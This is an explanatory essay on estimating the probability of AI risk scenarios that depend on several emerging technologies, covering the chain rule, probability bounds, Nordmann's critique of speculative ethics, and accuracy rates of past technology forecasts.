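# How to judge AI risk scenarios that depend on several emerging technologies

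## What a stacked claim is and the probability needed to judge it

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) join it to a second technology that is still immature, such as synthetic biology, brain interfaces or molecular-scale manufacturing. The feared outcome then depends on several uncertain developments. A hypothetical scenario might require that an AI system designs a harmful device, existing factories are able to make it, somebody makes it in large numbers, and the defences against it fail. If any one of these does not happen, the disaster cannot happen in this way.

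A *stacked claim* is a prediction that comes true only if several uncertain developments all happen. Each of these developments is a *link*, and the invented case has four. A *route* is one complete chain of links that leads to the outcome, and an outcome may have several routes.

### Links and routes

Risk analysts use other names for similar ideas. The closest term to "route" in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is "risk scenario", which means a sequence of causal steps from a hazard, often an AI model's capability, to a harm. Analysts can then assign a probability to each step.

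The steps need to be judged separately because evidence for one may be no evidence for the next. For example, an AI system's ability to produce excellent designs is little evidence that factories can make them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a sequence from a hazardous use of AI through real-world effects, wide propagation, failed intervention and a civilization-scale catastrophe to failed recovery and a permanent loss. They argue that each transition needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. They also point out that blocking one step lowers the risk from that pathway only, so any conclusion about the overall risk requires looking at the alternative pathways.

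The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which a disaster needs all of several conditions, and a disjunctive model as one in which any one of them is enough. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith modelled existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI conjunctively, with six conditions. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the danger from advanced AI is disjunctive. Both forms are simplifications, because a disaster might happen either if C1 and C2 are both true or if C3 is true.

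The outcome is therefore at least as probable as any one route to it. Carlsmith (2022) accepts that the estimates for the six-condition argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* are lower bounds, because a catastrophe of the same kind could happen even if some of the premises were false.

### Joint probability, conditional probability and the chain rule

The *joint probability* of a set of links is the probability that all of them hold. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one link given that certain others hold, written P(B given A). The two are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, count sixteen different probabilities for a situation with only two events: four for the single events and their opposites, four joint and eight conditional. Somebody who asks "how likely is large-scale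 production of the device?" might mean its probability as things stand today or its probability once a working design exists, and the two can differ widely.

The *chain rule* connects the two kinds of probability. For three links A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A fourth link, D, adds the factor P(D given A and B and C), and so on for longer chains.

Suppose a forecaster gives the AI design a probability of 0.5 and, given the design, a probability of 0.4 that factories can make the device. The forecaster then assigns 0.5 to large-scale production given both earlier steps, and 0.3 to the defences failing given all three. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. Equivalently, out of 1,000 possible futures, the design appears in 500, factories can make the device in 200 of those 500, large-scale production follows in 100 of the 200, and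 the defences fail in 30 of the 100.

The chain rule holds for any events, however they influence one another. It also works in any order, since P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), so a forecaster can start with whichever link is easiest to estimate. Fully describing how four yes-or-no links depend on one another takes fifteen numbers, but the chain rule needs only four because it covers just the case in which every link holds.

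### When plain multiplication is allowed

Multiplying the separate probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), is a different calculation from the chain rule. For two links, it gives the right answer when they are *independent*, meaning that one occurring does not change the probability of the other. Then P(B given A) equals P(B), and the chain rule reduces to the plain product.

Multiplying the probabilities of three or more links can give the wrong answer even if every pair of links is independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins, let A be heads on the first, B heads on the second, and C both coins matching. Each event has probability one half, and any two of them are independent. But if A and B both happen, C is certain, so the probability of all three is one quarter, while multiplying their probabilities gives one eighth.

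A British murder trial shows the harm that can come from multiplying probabilities without evidence that the events are independent. Sally Clark had lost two infants, and the prosecution's medical witness took a published estimate of the frequency of sudden infant death in similar families, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million. The court convicted Clark of murder, and she spent three years in prison. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Peter Green called the calculation invalid because it assumed, without empirical support, that such deaths arise independently within families. There were strong reasons to think this assumption false, because unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. Green added that the error was probably very large and almost certainly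 ran against the defendant. Stegmüller and colleagues describe the same misunderstanding in the Australian case of Kathleen Folbigg, who lost four children and left prison only in 2023, after scientists had found a gene mutation in the family.

The links of a stacked claim often share causes too. Faster progress in AI might help with both the design and manufacture of a device, in which case multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a result. Some links can happen only if earlier ones do. Large-scale production happens in 100 of the 1,000 futures above, so its separate probability is 0.1. That figure already accounts for the design and the capable factories, because production requires both. A forecaster who multiplies the separate probabilities of the first three links gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the probability that all three happen is 0.1.

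Dependence between the links can also make the product of their separate probabilities too high. For example, large-scale production of a dangerous device might alarm governments into building better defences, which would make the last link less likely when the others hold.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, reports that some simpler AI risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. These include some models in the style of FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method for estimating cyber risk). The paper discusses Bayesian networks as a remedy. These are diagrams whose arrows show which events depend on which, as in a cyberattack whose later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Large networks take a lot of computation and require somebody to supply many probabilities.

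### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

A forecaster who knows the probability of each link, but not how the links depend on one another, can still put bounds on the joint probability. It is at most the smallest single probability, since the whole chain cannot be more likely than its least likely link. For two links, A and B, it is also at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that sum is negative.

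If link A has a probability of 0.7 and link B has a probability of 0.6, then out of 100 possible futures, A holds in 70 and B in 60. A fails in only 30 futures, so at least 30 of the 60 futures with B must also have A, and at most all 60 do. The probability that both links hold is therefore between 0.3 and 0.6, and it is 0.42 if the links are independent. It is uncertain only because we don't know P(B given A), which could be anywhere from about 0.43 to about 0.86.

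For longer chains the lower bound is the sum of the probabilities minus one less than the number of links. A few cases show how the range behaves:

| Separate probabilities | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Four links of 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| Four links of 0.7 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Two links of 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

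The last row matters most for catastrophes, whose links are often improbable. When both links are rare, the probability calculated by assuming independence is near the bottom of the possible range, and strong dependence could make the true probability a hundred times larger.

The bounds are a quick test of other people's numbers. Whatever the subject, someone who gives a stacked claim a probability of 0.5 and one of its links 0.3 has made a mistake, as has someone who gives each of four links 0.9 and the whole chain 0.2. Usually, though, the range between the bounds is too wide to settle a practical question, so the forecaster still has to estimate the conditional probabilities.

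### Where talk of "converging technologies" came from

*Converging technologies* are fields that people expect to produce more together than apart. The word "convergence" came from the computer, multimedia and entertainment industries of the 1990s, according to *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, Coenen, Rader and Fleischer's report on a Brussels conference of September 2004. The US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held a workshop on improving human performance in December 2001. Its report, published in June 2002, applied the idea to nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). A European Commission expert group responded in 2004 with a looser definition, covering any technologies or bodies of knowledge that help one another towards a shared aim. The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025) extends the term further, to synthetic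 biology, neurotechnology, quantum technologies and Earth observation from space, and names AI as one of the main forces behind convergence.

Arguments about AI risk had combined technologies before the NBIC report. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened humanity with extinction. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that the products of all three could copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. Joy had been reading the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was prominent in the AI debate around 1990. Coenen and colleagues found that the NBIC debate revived many arguments from that earlier debate.

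The vocabulary of convergence is now common in AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion of risks "at the convergence" of AI and biology. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's summary of a 2024 summit on military AI (GCSP, 2025) warns that the convergence of AI with neurotechnology and synthetic biology could create new threats of mass destruction. The Federation's *Converging Risks* takes a broader view, attributing AI risk to interactions between capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure around them.

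"Convergence" is a poor guide to probability, however, because it doesn't specify whether a disaster would need all the technologies together or could come from any one of them. If a disaster needs AI, synthetic biology and a failure of defences, each added requirement can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Joy's argument is partly about the second case, in which self-copying robots, organisms or nanomachines might each do the damage alone, and each further candidate can only add to the danger.

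### The two opposite errors and the order of the task

People can make a stacked claim seem too likely by forgetting that its early links are uncertain. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), who edited the European group's report, criticised sentences that begin with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that needs attention now. One example is roughly "if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance." Someone who reasons this way has forgotten the "if" by the end of the sentence, and treats the probability of the last link given the others as the probability of the whole chain.

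A related mistake is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. It is common among professionals too. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) reports that 78.1% of 215 physicians surveyed about outcomes that needed two steps gave answers that exceeded the upper bound described above.

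The opposite error is the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which means making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability, or by ignoring other ways it could come true. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but adds that using very few premises can hide how much an argument assumes. So a forecaster cannot avoid both errors just by listing more or fewer stages.

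Judging a scenario works best in a fixed order. The first step is to split it into dated links, worded so that somebody can later check each one. The next is to find a starting estimate for each link in the record of past forecasts, both for single technologies and for combinations of them. Results from forecasting tournaments, which score people's probabilities against what happened, help to decide whose judgement deserves weight. Links that depend on progress in AI need separate treatment. The remaining steps are to check whether a vivid story has inflated the estimates, multiply the links' conditional probabilities, and add the probability of any other routes to the same outcome. The estimate can then inform a policy decision, and whoever made it should keep a record that others can score.

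## Splitting a scenario into dated links that can be checked

People usually describe risk scenarios briefly and leave out steps. A newspaper might reduce the four-link example above to "AI will soon design devices that nobody can stop". Before judging that claim, a forecaster has to write down everything that must happen for it to come true.

### Finding the links

The forecaster first lists the developments that the scenario mentions, then works backwards from the outcome, asking at each point what must already have happened. A development counts as a link only if the outcome could not happen in this way without it. Cheaper computer chips might make a disaster more likely, but if it could also happen with today's chips, cheaper chips are not a link. If the outcome could still happen without one of the links, through a different chain of events, the forecaster treats that chain as a separate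 route and leaves it until the end of the calculation.

Storytellers mostly leave out practical matters. For a scenario about a harmful device, these questions find many of the missing links:

- Can anybody make the device outside a laboratory, with equipment and materials they can get?
- Can they afford it, and would something cheaper do the same job?
- Can they make as many as the story needs?
- Will enough people or organisations use it, and in the way the story assumes?
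- Which safeguards or countermeasures would have to fail?

A simple promise can leave out a lot, as a medical case in *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) shows. The paper studied a "fertility chip" from the University of Twente, meant to let men test their sperm at home. The chip works on a simple physical principle. Each cell that passes between two electrodes briefly changes the electrical resistance, and the chip counts the changes. The public announcement added that men would do the test in private and hear the result from a gynaecologist. It did not explain how they would get the chip, how often they would have to repeat the test, or when the gynaecologist would trust it. The researchers developing the chip did not think it accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests, or to give a usable result from one measurement.

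Lucivero and colleagues use the term "fictive script" for the picture of future use that developers have in mind. They recommend writing it out in detail and showing it to people who know the setting, such as nurses and patients. They also suggest visiting the laboratory, because scientists discuss doubts there that they tend to leave out when seeking public support or funding. Both methods work equally well on a frightening scenario. Factory managers, for instance, may notice a missing production step that AI researchers and philosophers would not think of.

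### Dates, thresholds and judges

Each link then needs a date, a threshold and a judge. Without a date, the forecast can never be proved wrong, because its author can always say the development is still to come. The dates also have to follow the order in which the developments can happen. If large-scale production can begin only after the design is finished, the production link needs a later deadline than the design link.

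A threshold is a number or event that anybody can recognise, such as "AI systems produce a tenth of new factory designs in Germany". "AI transforms manufacturing" is too vague to be one. The threshold should match what the scenario depends on. If the disaster depends on reliable use by people who are not experts, a laboratory demonstration is not enough, even if it is easier to measure. A named organisation or a public record, such as a regulator's list of approvals, can determine whether the threshold has been met. It helps to agree in advance on a replacement in case the record stops appearing.

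Technology readiness levels provide ready-made thresholds for technical links. The US space agency NASA developed the scale, which now usually has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 3, they have shown experimentally that the critical function works, and at level 4, that the components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a realistic environment, and at level 7, in its real operating environment. At level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. A forecaster can therefore replace "brain implants will work" with "an independent review will put a brain implant for factory control at level 7 by 2035".

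The phrase "for factory control" matters because a level applies to a particular use. An implant that works in the homes of paralysed patients may be near the bottom of the scale as a tool for healthy workers. The levels also don't show how long the next step will take. A system at level 9 may still be rare, expensive or unpopular, so production, cost and adoption need separate thresholds.

Brey (2012), a philosopher of technology, makes a related distinction between research, which looks for basic techniques, and development, which designs devices. During research, people may not yet know which devices will result, so thinking about their consequences can be wholly speculative. If a scenario depends on how people will use a technology still at level 1 or 2, the forecaster will have to rely almost entirely on base rates.

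### When to stop splitting

A link is small enough when one body of evidence bears on it and one judge could settle it. "Factories adopt brain implants" is too big, because regulators decide whether the implants are safe enough to sell and factory owners decide whether to buy them. But splitting the regulators' decision into ten committee meetings would only add estimates that no evidence supports.

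A link should also stay whole if it has a good base rate. If a forecaster knows how often devices in late-stage trials win approval, that rate already accounts for all the ways approval can fail, and estimating each of them separately would probably be less accurate. Developments that almost always happen together should be kept in one link too. Each additional link is another chance to set a conditional probability too low, which is how the multiple-stage fallacy arises.

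### A worked example: brain–machine interfaces

One sentence of the 2002 NBIC report predicted that fast interfaces between human brains and machines would, among other things, transform factory work and ensure military superiority. The sentence has no deadline and no numbers. A forecaster in 2002 who allowed it twenty years might have split it like this, though others could reasonably choose different figures:

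| Link | Threshold | Deadline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Workers control a machine faster through a brain interface than by hand | 2010 | Two published trials |
| Safety | A regulator allows sales to healthy adults | 2014 | The regulator's public records |
| Production and cost | Companies sell 100,000 a year, each for less than a year's factory wage | 2018 | Company accounts |
| Factory use | A tenth of US factory workers use one at work | 2022 | A government labour survey |
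| Military advantage | Forces with interfaces regularly beat similar forces without them in exercises, and no rival has an equivalent | 2022 | An independent defence review |

The original sentence mentions speed, factories and military superiority but leaves out safety, production and cost. It also leaves out the condition about rivals, which matters because an interface that every army has gives none of them superiority.

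The speed link shows why numbers matter. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, according to which patients could send 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. With "a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. "A similar rate" could mean at least two things. If it means adding 38 bits per minute every four years, patients would reach about 173 in 2020, or some 22 letters a minute, which is far slower than speech. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 6,000 bits by the same count, and patients would pass that years before 2020 if the rate instead multiplied by twenty every four years, since it would reach 16,000 bits per minute by 2014.

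Nordmann also objected that no existing trend led from patients spelling out words by concentrating to people transmitting thoughts. A speed threshold therefore has to specify what the person is sending.

The cost link is doubtful for another reason. Nordmann pointed out that companies would improve data gloves, which turn hand movements into computer signals, long before anyone could consider buying a useful brain implant. If a glove does the same job without surgery, factory owners have little reason to pay for an implant, even if it works perfectly.

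Twenty years after the report, the prediction had clearly failed. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, did not announce until November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved what the company called the first US pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company uses to seek approval for sale. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that just over 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work and that the device remained experimental. Paradromics, which is developing an implant with a high data rate, began human trials in 2026 and was still running an early feasibility study in October. These devices are for people with paralysis or speech loss. The safety, production and factory links all missed their deadlines, so the whole claim is false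 regardless of the military link.

### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

Brain–machine interfaces were also one of Nordmann's main examples of "if and then" reasoning, in which people forget the "if". Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional", and the 2007 paper describes several ways people do it. In the brain–machine example, the conditional is that *if* scientists ever connect brains directly to machines, *then* machines that read minds will threaten our privacy.

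Some writers extend Moore's law, which describes the exponential growth in the number of components on a computer chip, to technology in general. Others ignore the difference between what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, and what is technically possible, meaning that humans can build it.

People can also shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that imagining 2050 without human-level AI requires a big assumption, so the arrival of intelligent machines within 50 years deserves consideration. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously.

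Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Time spent on mind-reading machines takes attention away from deep-brain stimulation, which already helps patients with tremors or severe depression but can also change their moods. Nordmann considered the response to global warming a better approach. People first checked whether the warming trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than starting with an ethics for life under water.

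In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Rip turned this criticism into a plea for "reality checks". The editors of a book on nanoethics had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip objected that attention is limited, so an irrelevant concern can take attention from questions that may matter more.

Nordmann and Rip's check on brain implants closely resembles a search for missing links. The brain adapts to an implant, and other parts of it may take over the functions that the implant was meant to read or control, so nobody could yet predict how the combined system would perform. The mind-reading scenarios also assume that linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology will advance as quickly as sensors and imaging, although those three fields usually progress much more slowly. Nordmann and Rip noted that in medicine,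 more data improve diagnosis only if researchers can connect the data causally to a disease.

They complained that hardly anyone has an incentive to perform such checks or to hold people accountable for their promises. Nordmann had earlier proposed specific remedies, which the blog post *Against nanoethics* lists. They include having historians and statisticians review Ray Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, and having a scientific academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility.

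### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is the wrong thing to criticize. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work might lead, and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. Roache thinks ethicists should do the most valuable work, whether or not it concerns the present or the most likely future. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis supports this, because preparing for even a very unlikely outcome is justified if the outcome is bad enough.

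Armin Grunwald took a middle position in 2010 and developed it in a later book chapter. He argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, but that speculators must make clear how much anybody knows about the future in question. He calls this work "explorative philosophy" and distinguishes it from applied ethics, which helps people with actual decisions. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation more positively, arguing that it can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

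Lucivero and colleagues agreed with Nordmann and Rip that ethicists should examine promises before discussing their consequences, but they thought a reality check limited to technical possibility would miss too much. They divided a promise into claims about *feasibility* (the device will work), *usability* (people will use it as planned) and *desirability* (it will meet a real need). For the fertility chip, claims about the electrodes concern feasibility, claims about home testing concern usability, and claims about the benefit to couples concern desirability.

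According to Lucivero and colleagues, promises about feasibility are often too bold, and promises about usability are too, though less often. Claims about desirability are usually too conservative, because they assume that people's values will stay the same. The contraceptive pill, for example, weakened one of the main moral objections to homosexuality by separating sex from procreation.

Most links in a stacked claim concern feasibility or usability. Desirability matters too, because a change in values can alter adoption. A forecaster who gives widespread brain implants a low probability because people find them repulsive today is assuming that people will still feel that way in twenty years. However, Lucivero and colleagues define a plausible claim as one that a particular audience finds convincing, which does not make it probable. Their methods are good for finding links but do not assign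 probabilities to them.

### What survives of the critique

Nordmann was right about the dropped "if". Dropping it is a mistake in reasoning whatever the subject, and distinguishing physical from technical possibility helps to find where it happens. The demand for reality checks is also still sound, and a list of dated links is a practical way to carry one out.

The argument from scarce concern is weaker, because it justifies ranking problems but not ignoring all the improbable ones. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and another has an even chance of killing 100. The expected deaths are 1,000 and 50, so the unlikely scenario deserves more attention, other things being equal. If its probability were 1 in a million, the expected number would be one and the order would reverse. Roache's reply therefore works only for somebody who has estimated the probability,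 a step missing from "if and then" reasoning.

Nordmann's side of the exchange with Bostrom looks weaker now than it did in 2007. Bostrom's claim was weak evidence that human-level AI would arrive by 2050, but AI has since advanced so far that the possibility clearly deserved attention. Nordmann also suggested that reasonable extrapolations can be recognised by whether they guide research that is already funded. This test shows which visions influence the present, but funders support many projects that fail, and some important developments begin without their support.

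### The critique applied to AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use Nordmann's criticism in a review of academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in September 2024, found 233 entries and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant work. Their main finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the links that AI development depends on, meaning material, economic and political conditions such as chips, training data, server farms and investment. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing.

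They found a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, argued that physical limits on making smaller transistors and declining research productivity would slow the growth of AI. Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist for reading such papers. Its questions include whether the author expects linear or exponential growth, what would count as proof that AI had reached general intelligence, and whether the author gains from drawing attention to the danger.

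These are useful questions, but the review does not support its stronger conclusion, that the feared futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Much of the argument about AI risk appears in books, blogs and reports outside the two databases, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, a link missing from a scenario may still be likely to hold. If investment and chip production are very likely to continue, adding them to the chain hardly lowers its probability. AI has also improved quickly since the search, despite the bottlenecks that Thorstad described. Some of the background conditions that Bareis and colleagues want authors to consider, such as inflation or the rise of Africa, may not be links, because an AI disaster could happen with or without them.

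Bareis and colleagues also object to the many numerical estimates in these papers, because precise figures can make a guess look like expert knowledge. They hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. One of their examples is the philosopher Leonard Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. That date is too distant to help anybody now, but splitting the claim into links with deadlines in the next few years would let people find out much sooner whether events are following the predicted path. A numerical forecast with a deadline and a judge is also easier to criticise than a verbal judgement of plausibility, because it can be shown to be wrong.

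### Forecast or example?

Some stories are thought experiments, not predictions. Nordmann had no objection to philosophers who imagine a brain in a vat or a person free to choose a new body, because they learn from such stories without believing them. Problems begin when readers mistake a thought experiment for a prediction. Nordmann and Rip noticed that social scientists can cause the same confusion when they show the public dramatic visions of the future to get interesting reactions.

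Writers on AI risk also often use a story as one example of a wider class. Someone might describe an AI system that takes over by building tiny machines to illustrate the claim that a sufficiently capable system would find *some* way to take over. Showing that the machines are impossible would refute the story but leave most of the wider claim intact. Adding detail to the story would not strengthen the wider claim.

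The simplest way to tell whether a scenario is a forecast or an example is to ask what its author would do if one of the links turned out to be false. If the author would substantially lower the probability of the outcome, the scenario is a forecast, and a forecaster can split it into links as written. If the author would just replace the technology in that link with something else, the scenario is an example. The links to estimate are then the ones that every scenario of its kind needs, such as an AI system that has the goal of taking over and people who fail to stop it.

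Wording can also help distinguish a forecast from an example. "By 2035" usually introduces a forecast, while "one way this could happen" usually introduces an example. But authors sometimes switch between the two. Someone may use a detailed story to argue for banning a particular machine, then call the story an illustration when an engineer objects that nobody can build the machine. The argument for the ban depends on the story being a forecast, so whoever proposes the ban has to defend the story's details.

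## Starting estimates from scored forecasts of single technologies

Once a scenario is split into links, each link needs a starting estimate. This usually comes from a *base rate*, which is how often forecasts or events of the same kind came true in the past. Several studies have scored old predictions about technology and found success rates from 14% to 76% for long-range forecasts. The studies defined success differently, so a forecaster needs to know how a study scored its predictions before using its rate.

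### A list from 1967

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked how many had arrived.

Eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as right. The experts gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right. In each of Albright's eight other fields, which included defence, materials, health, and biotechnology and agriculture, half or fewer were right.

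Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how many successes Kahn and Wiener had expected. They said they would accept all but 5–10% of the predictions, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser (2017) reasoned that they must have thought every item on the main list was more than 83% likely, so they probably did expect 90–95 successes. This is a good argument, and it implies that they were badly overconfident. It doesn't show that they were bad at choosing technologies, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

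### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored a newer set of forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on future warfare, the findings of an Army project and an adventure novel. One prediction was that soldiers' helmets would carry cameras sending live video.

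Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four judging each one. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests (level 8 on the readiness scale), a company sold the system, or somebody was using it, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

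The average score was 0.76. It varied a lot between types of technology:

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The top three rows cover *informational technologies*, which mainly sense, process or send information. The other four cover *physical technologies*, which mainly act on matter. The 38 informational statements averaged 0.87, and the 43 physical ones averaged 0.65.

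Kott and Perconti also report results by two looser standards. The judges gave 66 of the 81 statements (81%) at least half marks, and 72 (89%) named a direction in which research had advanced and was still going on. The 89% is of little use for a stacked claim, because each link needs a working system, not just ongoing research. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy of military forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition. That matches the 2018 results, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as independent confirmation.

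### Forecasts that had to get the date right

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. A forecast counted as correct only if its predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, under this test, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further ahead did.

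Open Philanthropy then paid the same research group for a larger study of forecasts looking ten years or more ahead. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them, on subjects from population to space technology. It used the same 30% rule, but accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. For the 128 technology forecasts it was 37%. The earlier figure of 14% may therefore depend heavily on the particular forecasts in that sample, and 37% is the better starting point for a technology that has to arrive near a given date.

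Mullins also found that forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, so that figure is weak evidence about experts in general. More usefully, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

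### How 14% and 76% can both be correct

The main reason is that the studies treat dates differently. Suppose somebody predicted in 1995 that a technology would exist in 2020. Fye and colleagues would allow an error of seven and a half years either way, so the technology would have to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti would accept any date up to 2020. If the technology arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail Fye and colleagues' test but pass Kott and Perconti's. In one extreme case, a forecaster predicted in 1964 that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the bazooka had existed since 1942.

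Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, 152 (36%) came true within the allowed period, but 236 (56%) came true at some point. Wrong dates therefore account for half of the gap between 36% and 76%.

Selection and wording probably explain much of the rest. Kott and Perconti left out publications with few technical details and statements too vague to judge, but some of the forecasts they kept were easy, such as that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Others were vague enough that the judges had to guess what the forecaster had meant, and a generous guess raises the score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that these studies rarely have a baseline for how hard the forecasts were, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Without one, a high score may only mean that the forecasters chose safe subjects.

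Kott and Perconti also removed caveats. If a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they scored it as a claim that the technology would be available by then. This probably lowered the average, because it treated tentative claims as firm ones. Mullins instead excluded forecasts with words such as "may" and "could". As a result, we can't tell from either study whether forecasters were less confident about the predictions that failed.

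None of these scores counts technologies that arrived unpredicted. A forecaster who made one safe prediction and missed everything else would score 100%. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the difficulties of judging. It matters for risk because a hit rate applies only to technologies that somebody has already named, and a disaster could also come from one that nobody had thought of.

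### Why informational forecasts did better

The gap between informational and physical technologies is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti calculated that a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if half marks count as a success, and about 3.5% of the time if they don't. Both percentages are somewhat too low, because Kott and Perconti treated the statements as independent, and many of the informational ones describe the same development, a network that links sensors, drones and commanders. But Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made a generation earlier, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Transport forecasts also fit the pattern. Researchers at HSE, a Russian university, found that those from the past 50 years were no more than 25% accurate on average, with the worst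 results in aviation and rail.

The cause is less clear. Albright suggested that computing followed steady trends already visible in 1967. Capabilities rose and costs fell, which let more people experiment and kept the trend going. But steady trends don't seem to be the whole explanation, because weapons for targets in sight had the lowest score in the table even though they followed steady trends too. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, an article for War on the Rocks, Kott describes a measure of the power of direct-fire weapons, from bows to tanks, that has grown fairly regularly since about 1300. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a similar trend for small arms since at least 1200.

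The speed of the trend may matter more than its steadiness. Kott's measure of direct-fire weapons has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s, while the performance of computer chips has doubled about every two. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the performance that a new device needs by a factor of ten, a little over three doublings. The device would arrive about seven years late if performance improved as fast as it has for computer chips, but 50 years late at the rate for direct-fire weapons. Faster progress shortens the delay caused by such errors, which would explain the results better than steadiness alone, although nobody has tested this explanation on the scored forecasts.

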